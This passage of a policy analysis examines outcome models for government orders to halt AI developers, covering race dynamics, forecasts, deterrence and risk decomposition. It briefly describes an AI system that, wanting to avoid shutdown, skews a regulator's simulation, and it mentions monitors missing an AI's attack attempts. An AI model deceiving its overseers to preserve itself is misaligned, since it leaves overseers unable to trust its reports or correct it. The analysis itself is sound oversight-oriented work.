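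Payne's games are more directly relevant if officials plan to use language models as advisers, because a model's failure to suggest concessions would then itself be a serious fault. An official who asks such a model how to respond to a defiant company might never hear about offering better terms.

### Asking a developer's product about the developer

Payne's three models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies a government is most likely to want to restrain. If a regulator uses a company's model to simulate what happens after closing that company, the result depends on a player the company trained. The model could favour its maker because someone trained it to, or because it learned from text in which the company describes itself as responsible. A competitor's model may not be neutral either, since the competitor would gain from the closure.

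A regulator can test for this kind of bias by running the same scenario many times and swapping only the companies' names. If Claude recommended closing OpenAI in 40% of the runs and Anthropic in 15%, with the facts otherwise identical, the regulator would know not to rely on Claude for this decision. But the test could miss a subtler bias, because a model might recognise a company from the details of the case even under a false name.

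The company also controls access to the model. It can cut off the regulator's account during a dispute, or update the model between two runs so that nobody can repeat the first. It may also be able to see the regulator's scenarios, which would show it which orders the government is considering and what would make the government back down. Running an open-weight model on government computers avoids these problems, though that model may be less capable and will have its own biases.

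The problem is more basic if the model is itself the suspected danger. A system that wanted to avoid a shutdown could play the government as timid or make every intervention end in disaster. It wouldn't need to break any rules, because the regulator asked it to invent what happens next. Officials with reason to suspect a system of deception should not let it, or a closely related model from the same company, take any part in the exercise used to decide its future.

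## Modelling what an intervention would change

Whether officials should order a developer to stop depends on the order's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it would make to what happens. Officials need an outcome model to calculate this effect. Even certainty that the developer will cause a catastrophe doesn't by itself justify the order, because another company might cause the same catastrophe a few weeks later.

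### How much time a stop buys

In the simplest case, a government stops the leading developer for six months and its nearest rival is three months behind. The rival reaches the dangerous capability three months after the leader would have, so the stop delays that capability by three months instead of six, and the rival takes the lead.

Now suppose there are four companies. At their current speed, A would reach the capability in month 12, B in month 15, C in month 17 and D, which is in another country, in month 19. The table shows how long an order delays the first arrival and which company arrives first.

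| Who must stop | Six-month stop | Twelve-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months, B first | 3 months, B first |
| A and B | 5 months, C first | 5 months, C first |
| A, B and C | 6 months, A first | 7 months, D first |
| All four | 6 months, A first | 12 months, A first |

The delay is the length of the stop or the gap between the leader and the closest developer the order doesn't cover, whichever is shorter. If B were one month behind, stopping A alone for a month or more would cause a one-month delay. If B were nine months behind, a six-month stop would cause a six-month delay, and A would still be ahead.

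To turn a delay into a change in risk, suppose that A's system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, that each of the others' systems has a 5% chance, and that each month of delay lets safety researchers cut 0.2 percentage points from the risk of whichever system comes first. Stopping A alone for six months raises the risk from 4% to 4.4%, because B, which is more careless, then finishes first after only a short delay. Stopping both A and B for six months leaves the risk at 4%, and stopping A, B and C lowers it to 2.8%. Extending the stop on all three to twelve months brings the risk back up to 3.6%, because D then finishes first. Stopping A alone for two months also gives 3.6%.

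D's gap in this example is realistic. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts Chinese developers about seven months behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The project estimates that the best score is rising by about 15 points a year, so seven months corresponds to about nine points. The comparison leaves out systems that companies haven't released, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

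The gaps between A, B and C are invented. But Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that he did not expect any company to have as large a lead as the fictional leading company has in *AI 2027*. If he is right, an order against a single American company would probably gain little time.

The example also leaves out what the companies learn from one another. If B, C and D get a third of their progress from copying A, they will slow down while A is stopped. B would then arrive in month 17, and a six-month stop for A alone would delay the first arrival by five months instead of three. But B might hire A's idle researchers and arrive sooner. The wording of the order also matters, because a company that is barred from training models but allowed to do research could catch up quickly afterwards.

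Covering every developer avoids most of these problems, but it needs an agreement between states. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing everyone down so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal, Plan A, is a verified deal between the United States and China. It would prohibit rapid jumps in capability driven by AI systems that do AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that the planners expect the treaty to fall apart eventually. Slowing down would then help only if research on controlling AI systems had moved ahead of research on making them more capable. The worked example includes this condition by assuming that each month of delay removes 0.2 points of risk. If delay removed no risk, even the twelve-month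 stop for all four companies would leave the risk at 4%.

### A model of slower computing growth

A government could also limit how fast developers add computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a small outcome model that predicts how this would affect the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from the research organisation METR. A system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

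The time horizon Y depends on training computing power C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, which use computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues combine this result with the steady growth of both computing power and the time horizon from 2019 to 2025. Together, these imply that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves that of the time horizon.

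Suppose the time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. It needs about 7.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which takes 52 months. If a government halves the growth of computing power, each doubling takes 14 months and the horizon reaches a working month after 103 months, a delay of more than four years. But if the danger begins at a horizon of two hours, the same policy delays it by only seven months. A limit on growth therefore gains much more time when the danger is distant.

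Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The predicted straight-line relationship, on logarithmic scales, explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line seems to flatten at the top.

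A bigger weakness is that the model assumes only computing power limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra computing power. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, but their result still can't reassure an official whose main worry is that AI systems will take over AI research.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

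The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to include that possibility. It uses inputs such as the leading company's computing power, the size of its research staff and the current trend in time horizons to calculate how fast the company's software improves. Better software and more computing power produce more capable AI systems, which then do some of the research and speed up further software improvements. This speedup is limited because ideas get harder to find, and because researchers who can write code instantly still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

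The program models this loop in three stages. The first ends when a company develops an Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all of its coding. The second ends when AI systems also match the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. At that point the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves and may reach superintelligence.

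Nobody knows the right value for most of the inputs, so the forecasters give each one a range. The computer draws a value from every range, simulates the whole history, records the dates and starts again with new values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. One run might combine fast progress with a low requirement for automated coding and finish in 2028, while another combines slow progress with a high requirement and finishes in 2040. If 30% of runs produce an Automated Coder by a certain year, the model's probability for that year is 30%. That figure reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about the inputs, so poorly chosen ranges would make it unreliable.

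The resulting range of forecasts is very wide. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the model's output for factors it leaves out, and in December 2025 gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by some time in 2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. With his inputs, getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence took less than a year in 26% of runs, but in others progress stalled until the company acquired more computing power.

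### The dispute over the earlier model

This model replaced the one behind *AI 2027*, which attracted detailed criticism. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code that forecast the arrival of superhuman coders. His main target was a "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

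4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months wherever it starts. One reader shortened the starting horizon by a factor of sixty billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date for superhuman coders moved to 2035, but the most common date was still in 2026, so that date clearly does not come from the data.

titotal found several other problems. The curve labelled "exponential" also bent upwards, because the program added a boost from AI systems helping with research. Run backwards, the same boost implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the real effect of AI assistance at 3% to 30%. A curve fitted to the results of a research benchmark never entered the simulation, which used the forecasters' own guesses for the date instead. And a graph that members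 of the team had shared in public did not come from the model at all.

He also showed that the data left the forecast very uncertain. He fitted two curves to the only 11 data points available, and both matched about equally well, but the time horizon reached infinity by 2030 on one and was only a few months in that year on the other. Under six plausible accounts of the trend, he got arrival dates ranging from within a year to never.

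Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes and paid him a $500 bounty. They agreed that the public graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. But they kept their core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the criticism would not change their median date much, and later edited this to say it plausibly would.

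The deeper disagreement was about what to do when an important effect can't yet be measured. titotal thinks a forecaster should leave out complications that lack evidence, because each one gives the forecaster more room to reach the answer they already believe. Lifland thinks that leaving out an effect amounts to guessing that it is zero, which may be worse than a rough estimate. Both have a point, but a government that plans to close a company needs to know whether a forecast rests on judgement or on a measured trend. An experienced forecaster's judgement, written out as equations so that others can inspect it, is useful evidence, but it is much weaker than a trend that gives the same date whoever extrapolates it.

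### How the dates moved

The new model of December 2025 shows how much a model's structure can affect its forecast. With median inputs, the superexponential version of the old model gave January 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, while the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
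| AI systems speed up research less before they can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from correcting the model rather than from news about AI. For example, the forecasters hadn't realised that the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research, and correcting this accounted for part of the first change.

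The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasts then moved earlier again. Between the start of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons seen since 2024, so both forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was also impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone makes his date about six months earlier.

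A later update in 2026 again moved the medians earlier, but only slightly. By then the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI systems speed up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But they share the rest of the model, and the same forecasters set the inputs, so they are far from independent. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

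### Which assumptions matter for an intervention

The method based on programmers' speed can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI assistance now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. To reach that level, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

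The present speed-up is uncertain. A staff survey at Anthropic suggested a factor of four, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, figures METR itself thought were too low. The wait is 13 months if the speed-up starts at four, and 45 months if it starts at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. Carefully measuring how much AI systems help programmers today could therefore be more valuable than another year of work on the equations.

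The forecast date also depends on the shape of the trend. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that a purely exponential trend in time horizons would move his date from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

Officials deciding whether to stop a company may need the date less than they think. If every company in the four-company example took two years longer, the delays in the table would not change, because they depend only on the gaps between the companies. Officials can use the date to judge how long they can wait before acting, but the effect of acting depends more on how much AI speeds up AI research.

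Suppose a government freezes computing power just after AI systems take over all AI research, and the next doubling of the resulting research speedup takes six months. In the median case of the December model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so five doublings would take about 45 months. In 38% of the simulations, doublings got faster instead. If each took 30% less time than the last, as the *AI 2027* model assumed, five doublings would take about 17 months and the freeze would hardly restrain the company. An official who relied on Whitfill and colleagues' model would miss this possibility.

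The AI Futures Project has since made its forecasts explicitly conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore estimate what would happen if nobody intervened, but deciding whether to act also requires an estimate of what an intervention would change. The latest version of the model also simulates the leading company's training run, so analysts can use it to estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power. Robust decision making would favour a policy that still does some good when the feedback is strong.

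### A race in which information is dangerous

These models treat a company's behaviour as fixed, but an intervention can change how carefully its rivals behave. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple model of a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

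A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

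Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what teams know of one another's capability. The table shows the results for some example values.

| Teams | Enmity e | Role of skill µ | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
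| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

In the first row, two teams that know nothing both choose full safety. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point. But the cut would also add a 1% risk of disaster to the half of cases in which that team would have won anyway, which cancels out the gain.

This balance disappears once teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak would rarely win with full precautions, so it has little to lose by cutting them. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could overtake it and still keep a safety of nearly 0.2. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the second team could win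 only by making disaster certain. The leader then wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

This gives officials a reason to look at the gaps an order would leave between developers. In the four-company example, stopping A, B and C for six months kept A in front but reduced its lead from three months to one. If A responded by dropping precautions, much of the fall in risk from 4% to 2.8% could disappear. A regulator that collects progress reports from every developer might also do better to keep them confidential.

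The last row of the table shows that this isn't a general rule: when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, public information is safer than private information, though still worse than none. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement, which could take them out of the race. The model covers only information about capability. Evidence that the technology is more dangerous than the teams believed could make all of them more careful, but in the model they already know the exact risk they are taking. The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured e or µ for real companies.

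### Deterrence between states

A state that is losing the race can cut corners, or it can disable the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises an argument that is mainly about incentives. A state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Because its rivals would lose either way, they would probably threaten to sabotage the project before it finished, and a state that expected this might not start.

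A rival can weigh sabotage with the same threshold formula a government uses for intervention. Let q be the probability that the project would lead to one of the two bad outcomes. If sabotage would leave the rival 10 units worse off, including retaliation, and has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 100, the rival gains from attacking when q is above 20%. The leading state is deterred only if it believes its rival expects to gain from attacking, and would rather slow down than lose the project. In some of the Intelligence Rising games, the losing side attacked the leader, although players in a game don't suffer real retaliation.

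Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have criticised the proposal, according to Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)*. One of their concerns is whether a state can observe a rival's progress. If q is actually 40% but the state estimates 10%, it does nothing and deterrence fails. If q is 10% and the state estimates 40%, it attacks a project that was probably harmless. Such mistakes are plausible, since forecasters who study AI progress full-time have moved their own dates by years after correcting a model. There may also be little time to notice, as Lifland put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year at 30%.

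The critics also ask where the line is. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but a company can approach superintelligence through many small improvements, and no single one obviously justifies an attack. If the line is vague, a state may cross it without meaning to, or may edge forward because each step seems too small to provoke a response. A government could define the line by the computing power used in a training run, which is easier to check than capability, but any such limit would become too loose as algorithms improve.

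Their third concern is escalation. The possible responses range from espionage to physical attacks on data centres, and the target may not be able to tell a limited operation from the start of a war. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear deterrence works if a state can retaliate after an attack, but a rival has to stop superintelligence before it is built, so it has a reason to strike early whenever it doubts it will get another chance.

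In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses it, and governments can only choose whether to make it more stable. Longterm Wiki reports that supporters see deterrence as a basis for later cooperation and verification.

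This is a good answer to people who reject the proposal because they dislike the threat. It answers the critics' practical concerns less convincingly, because a state can have a strong motive to attack and still misjudge when to do it. If progress is hard to see and the line that would trigger an attack is vague, the incentives that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could lead to war as easily as to a standoff. Avoiding war therefore depends mostly on the stabilising measures, the most important of which is probably a reliable way for each side to see what the other is doing.

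In the race model, more information about rivals usually made disaster more likely, because teams could use it only to decide how many precautions to drop. Under an agreement with a believable penalty, states could use the same information to confirm that nobody was racing.

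## How far to trust a predicted catastrophe

An outcome model needs a starting estimate of the risk of catastrophe to compare a suspension with no suspension. That estimate was 4% for company A in the four-company example and 2% for the developer in the worked example. Analysts can't get it by counting past AI catastrophes, so they break the catastrophe into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. A mistake at any stage can move the final estimate across a threshold.

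### Building the number from its parts

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a well-known estimate of the probability that, by 2070, humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it against human wishes. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

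| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, very capable AI systems that make plans and understand strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
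| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Small disagreements about the premises compound. Someone who rates each premise ten points more likely, capped at 100%, gets 75%, 90%, 50%, 75%, 50% and 100%, which multiply to about 13%. Someone who rates each ten points less likely gets 1.6%. The first figure is about eight times the second, even though these two people could discuss any single premise and hardly notice that they disagree.

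When Carlsmith put in his own low and high values, the total probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

The multiplication also shows which premises matter most. The sixth premise is already at 95%, so new evidence that made it certain would raise the total by only a twentieth of its current value. Evidence that made the fifth certain would raise the total from 5% to nearly 13%. An official with money for one study should therefore spend it on whether people could still contain AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, rather than on how to define an existential catastrophe.

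Engineers have combined probabilities this way for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to a study of nuclear reactor safety that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used event trees, which start from a first failure and map what could follow, and fault trees, which work backwards from the disaster to its causes.

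Suppose an AI system can cause a certain harm only if it attempts an attack (20%), a monitor misses the attempt (10%) and an emergency cut-off fails (10%). A fault tree joins these events with an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities to give 0.2%. If there is also a 1% chance that a thief causes the harm with a stolen copy of the system, an OR gate combines the two routes to give about 1.2%.

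### Steps that fail together

The 0.2% is right only if the cut-off fails 10% of the time *when the monitor has already missed the attack*. If the cut-off depends on an alert from the monitor, it will nearly always fail in those cases, and the true figure is close to 2%. An analyst who looked up each part's failure rate separately and multiplied them would get a figure about ten times too low, even if both rates were correct.

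Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others. Modelling these connections is hard work, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects that includes such connections. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For example, an attack might have two steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time if the AI system is highly skilled and 10% of the time if it isn't. If there is a 30% chance that the system is highly skilled, each step succeeds 31% of the time on average. Multiplying 31% by 31% gives about a 10% chance that both steps succeed. The network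 calculates that chance separately for each skill level, then combines the results to get 20%, because the system's skill affects both steps.

Networks also make it easy to update every estimate when new evidence about one variable comes in. But the number of probabilities needed for a variable doubles with each yes-or-no cause. A variable with ten causes needs 1,024, and for AI catastrophes nearly all of them would be guesses. A standard network also can't represent a feedback loop, such as AI systems that improve AI research, so it leaves out the process that worries many people most.

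Carlsmith avoids the simplest form of the mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. But a person can write "given the first four premises" without imagining a world where they are true. The fifth premise concerns a world in which AI systems have just done damage comparable to six Hurricane Katrinas. A reader who thinks of today's chatbots instead might answer 10% rather than 40%, which would lower the total to 1.3%.

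### Routes left out and chains made long

A chain of premises describes one way for things to go wrong. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could take power even if some of his premises were false, for instance if someone built them out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI systems. Jackson and colleagues think that many existing methods may in effect produce lower bounds because they leave out some ways for things to go wrong. Such an estimate can still help a regulator compare two safeguards, but it is much less suited to showing that a system is safe enough.

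Officials should be careful about calling an estimate that omits some routes to catastrophe a "lower bound". Adding the missing routes can only raise the total, but the probabilities already included may be too high. If a 5% estimate omits half the routes and doubles the risk of the others, the two errors roughly cancel.

Long chains may also push the total probability down, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the "multiple stage fallacy". Most people hesitate to say that they are 99% sure of anything about the future. If a cautious analyst never gives a step more than 80%, the total can't be more than 33% for five steps, or much more than 1% for twenty. The analyst could make almost any catastrophe look negligible by splitting it into enough steps.

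The same trick can exaggerate the danger as easily as it can hide it. Someone who lists twenty things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80% chance, will conclude that survival is nearly hopeless.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as reasons why things will be fine. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, and he admits he was used to thinking in six premises. Giving the short version to one group and the long version to another would be more informative. If the groups' answers differed greatly, officials would know that the format had affected the estimates.

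Shortening the argument also has a drawback, because people who are asked a single question such as "Will AI destroy humanity?" can forget how many things have to happen first. Some events do require many steps. Vivid scenarios, such as those in the tabletop exercises, can make people overestimate how likely each step is.

### Models of AI misuse

The most detailed recent models deal with criminals and hostile states that use AI systems, where at least some data exist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a simple formula for the risk:

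risk = number of actors × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so improvements from AI at several stages multiply. If AI made each of five stages 20% more likely to succeed, an attempt would succeed about 2.5 times as often. For biological weapons, some stages involve physical work that AI systems affect less. This limit may not last, because laboratory automation is already turning some physical obstacles into problems of information. An analyst who tracks the estimate for each stage could notice the change before anyone uses it to do harm.

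Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied a fuller version to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. To connect the estimates to evidence, they asked how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given score on two cybersecurity tests.

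For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimated ranges into a range for the annual damage.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase, so a policy aimed only at keeping amateurs away from AI tools, for example, would miss much of it. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the tests got harder, so they were least certain about the more capable systems that would most worry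 a regulator.

The language models' probabilities were close to the experts', but the models often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, with narrower ranges. Their estimates may have been more accurate than the experts', or they may have been too low and too narrow. Nobody can yet say which, because there is no record of actual damage to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when AI systems help to estimate the danger of AI systems, especially if later systems have a reason to influence the answer.

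### Experts who don't converge

Estimates of the whole catastrophe vary even more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the probabilities that 1,321 AI researchers had given for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

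The choice of average can therefore settle a question on which the researchers still disagree. If an official thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the natural figure to use. But a minority of very worried respondents raises the mean, and there is some evidence from other forecasts that medians do well. The official should at least choose between the two before seeing which one supports the preferred policy.

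When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, their answers varied far less, with a median of 10% and most between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably repeating published opinion, including surveys like the one above. Their agreement adds almost no evidence, but a minister who consulted ten chatbots might mistake it for a consensus among experts.

The most careful attempt to bring people together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants included both superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on particular dangers. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics.

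*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that two groups of participants exchanged millions of words over several months and hardly changed their forecasts, even though the organisers rewarded them for persuading one another. They disagreed most about AI. An official can't assume that a few more meetings will produce an agreed number.

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers, which might have shown whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of them. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters badly. On average, the superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the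 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology. More importantly, participants with better short-term records were no more and no less worried about extinction than the others. So the AI results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. They are a good reason to distrust a low estimate that depends on slow progress, but only weak evidence against the view of someone who expected fast progress and thinks that people will keep control anyway.

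A smaller follow-up brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the gap between their forecasts of an existential catastrophe at about 20 percentage points, and estimates that only about one of those points would close. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would greatly reduce the population, make people very unhappy or cause extinction. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about when and how badly things could go wrong, and the timing is crucial for a government considering a suspension this year.

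None of these figures can be used directly as p in the threshold formula, because a forecast for the whole century covers every developer and many generations of AI systems, while an order restrains one developer now. Officials can use the surveys to see how widely informed opinion varies, but they still need an estimate for the specific case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* predicts that disagreement will last until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to, and concludes that waiting for consensus is not a workable strategy.

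### Why nobody can validate the model

Modellers can check flood predictions against records of past floods, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. As Jackson and colleagues point out, modellers of AI catastrophes are trying to prevent the events that would provide them. They therefore can't show that a model is right without waiting for the outcome it is meant to help prevent.

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that verifying or validating a model of a natural system is impossible, even with a long record of accurate predictions. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always interfere. Different models can also give the same results, so a match with observation doesn't show which one is true. Inferring that a model is right because its prediction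 came true is like inferring that it rained because the street is wet, when somebody may have washed a car. In their view, accurate predictions give a model only partial support, and its main value is in helping people explore a problem.

*Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) shows that modellers disagree about validation. Some have called it essential, others impossible, and others say that models can only be proved wrong. The dispute is partly about words, because a model can be false in detail and still be good enough for a purpose. Newton's physics, for example, works very well for bridges even though it is wrong about electrons. A model used to decide whether to act against a developer needs to be accurate enough to distinguish a risk below the threshold for action from one above it.

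*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) warns against confusing quantities inside a model with quantities in the real world. If 30% of a program's runs end in catastrophe, that figure describes only the program. It becomes an estimate of the real risk only when someone takes responsibility for claiming that the program resembles the world closely enough, and says how far off the figure could be. Thompson and Smith want modellers either to give decision-makers relevant information about the real target or to explain why today's models can't. A regulator could ask for either one in writing. Even after running a million simulations, an analyst may be unwilling to sign an estimate of the real risk.

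### The checks that remain

A model of an unprecedented event usually predicts some ordinary events along the way. Suppose an alarming model gives a 60% chance of a certain kind of incident this year, while the best alternative gives 20%. An official who now gives the alarming model a 25% chance of being right should raise that to 50% if the incident happens, and lower it to about 14% if it doesn't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked people to forecast a year of AI progress, partly to help track whether the world is following a course like the one in *AI 2027*.

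These checks test only the predictions whose dates have passed. If AI systems become capable as fast as a model predicted, its first premise gains support, but its prediction that they will seize power remains untested. Officials should therefore ask which part of the model a successful prediction supports before trusting the whole model more.

Modellers can also test a model against past data, ideally data they didn't use to build it. A model that can't reproduce the last five years probably shouldn't guide decisions about the next five. Success is weaker evidence, because models that fit the same data can still diverge in their predictions. The critic titotal, for example, fitted two curves to the same 11 data points on AI progress and got very different futures. For cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues note that sources disagree widely even about how much damage past attacks did, so a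 model may match one source's figures and contradict another's.

A second team can catch slips in the calculation by rebuilding the model without seeing the first team's code. If the second team also starts from different theories and data, it may catch deeper mistakes. Two models can help a regulator decide even when their totals differ. Suppose one model's estimate of annual damage is ten times the other's, but testing access averts more harm than a fine in both models. The regulator can then choose between those two measures without knowing the total.

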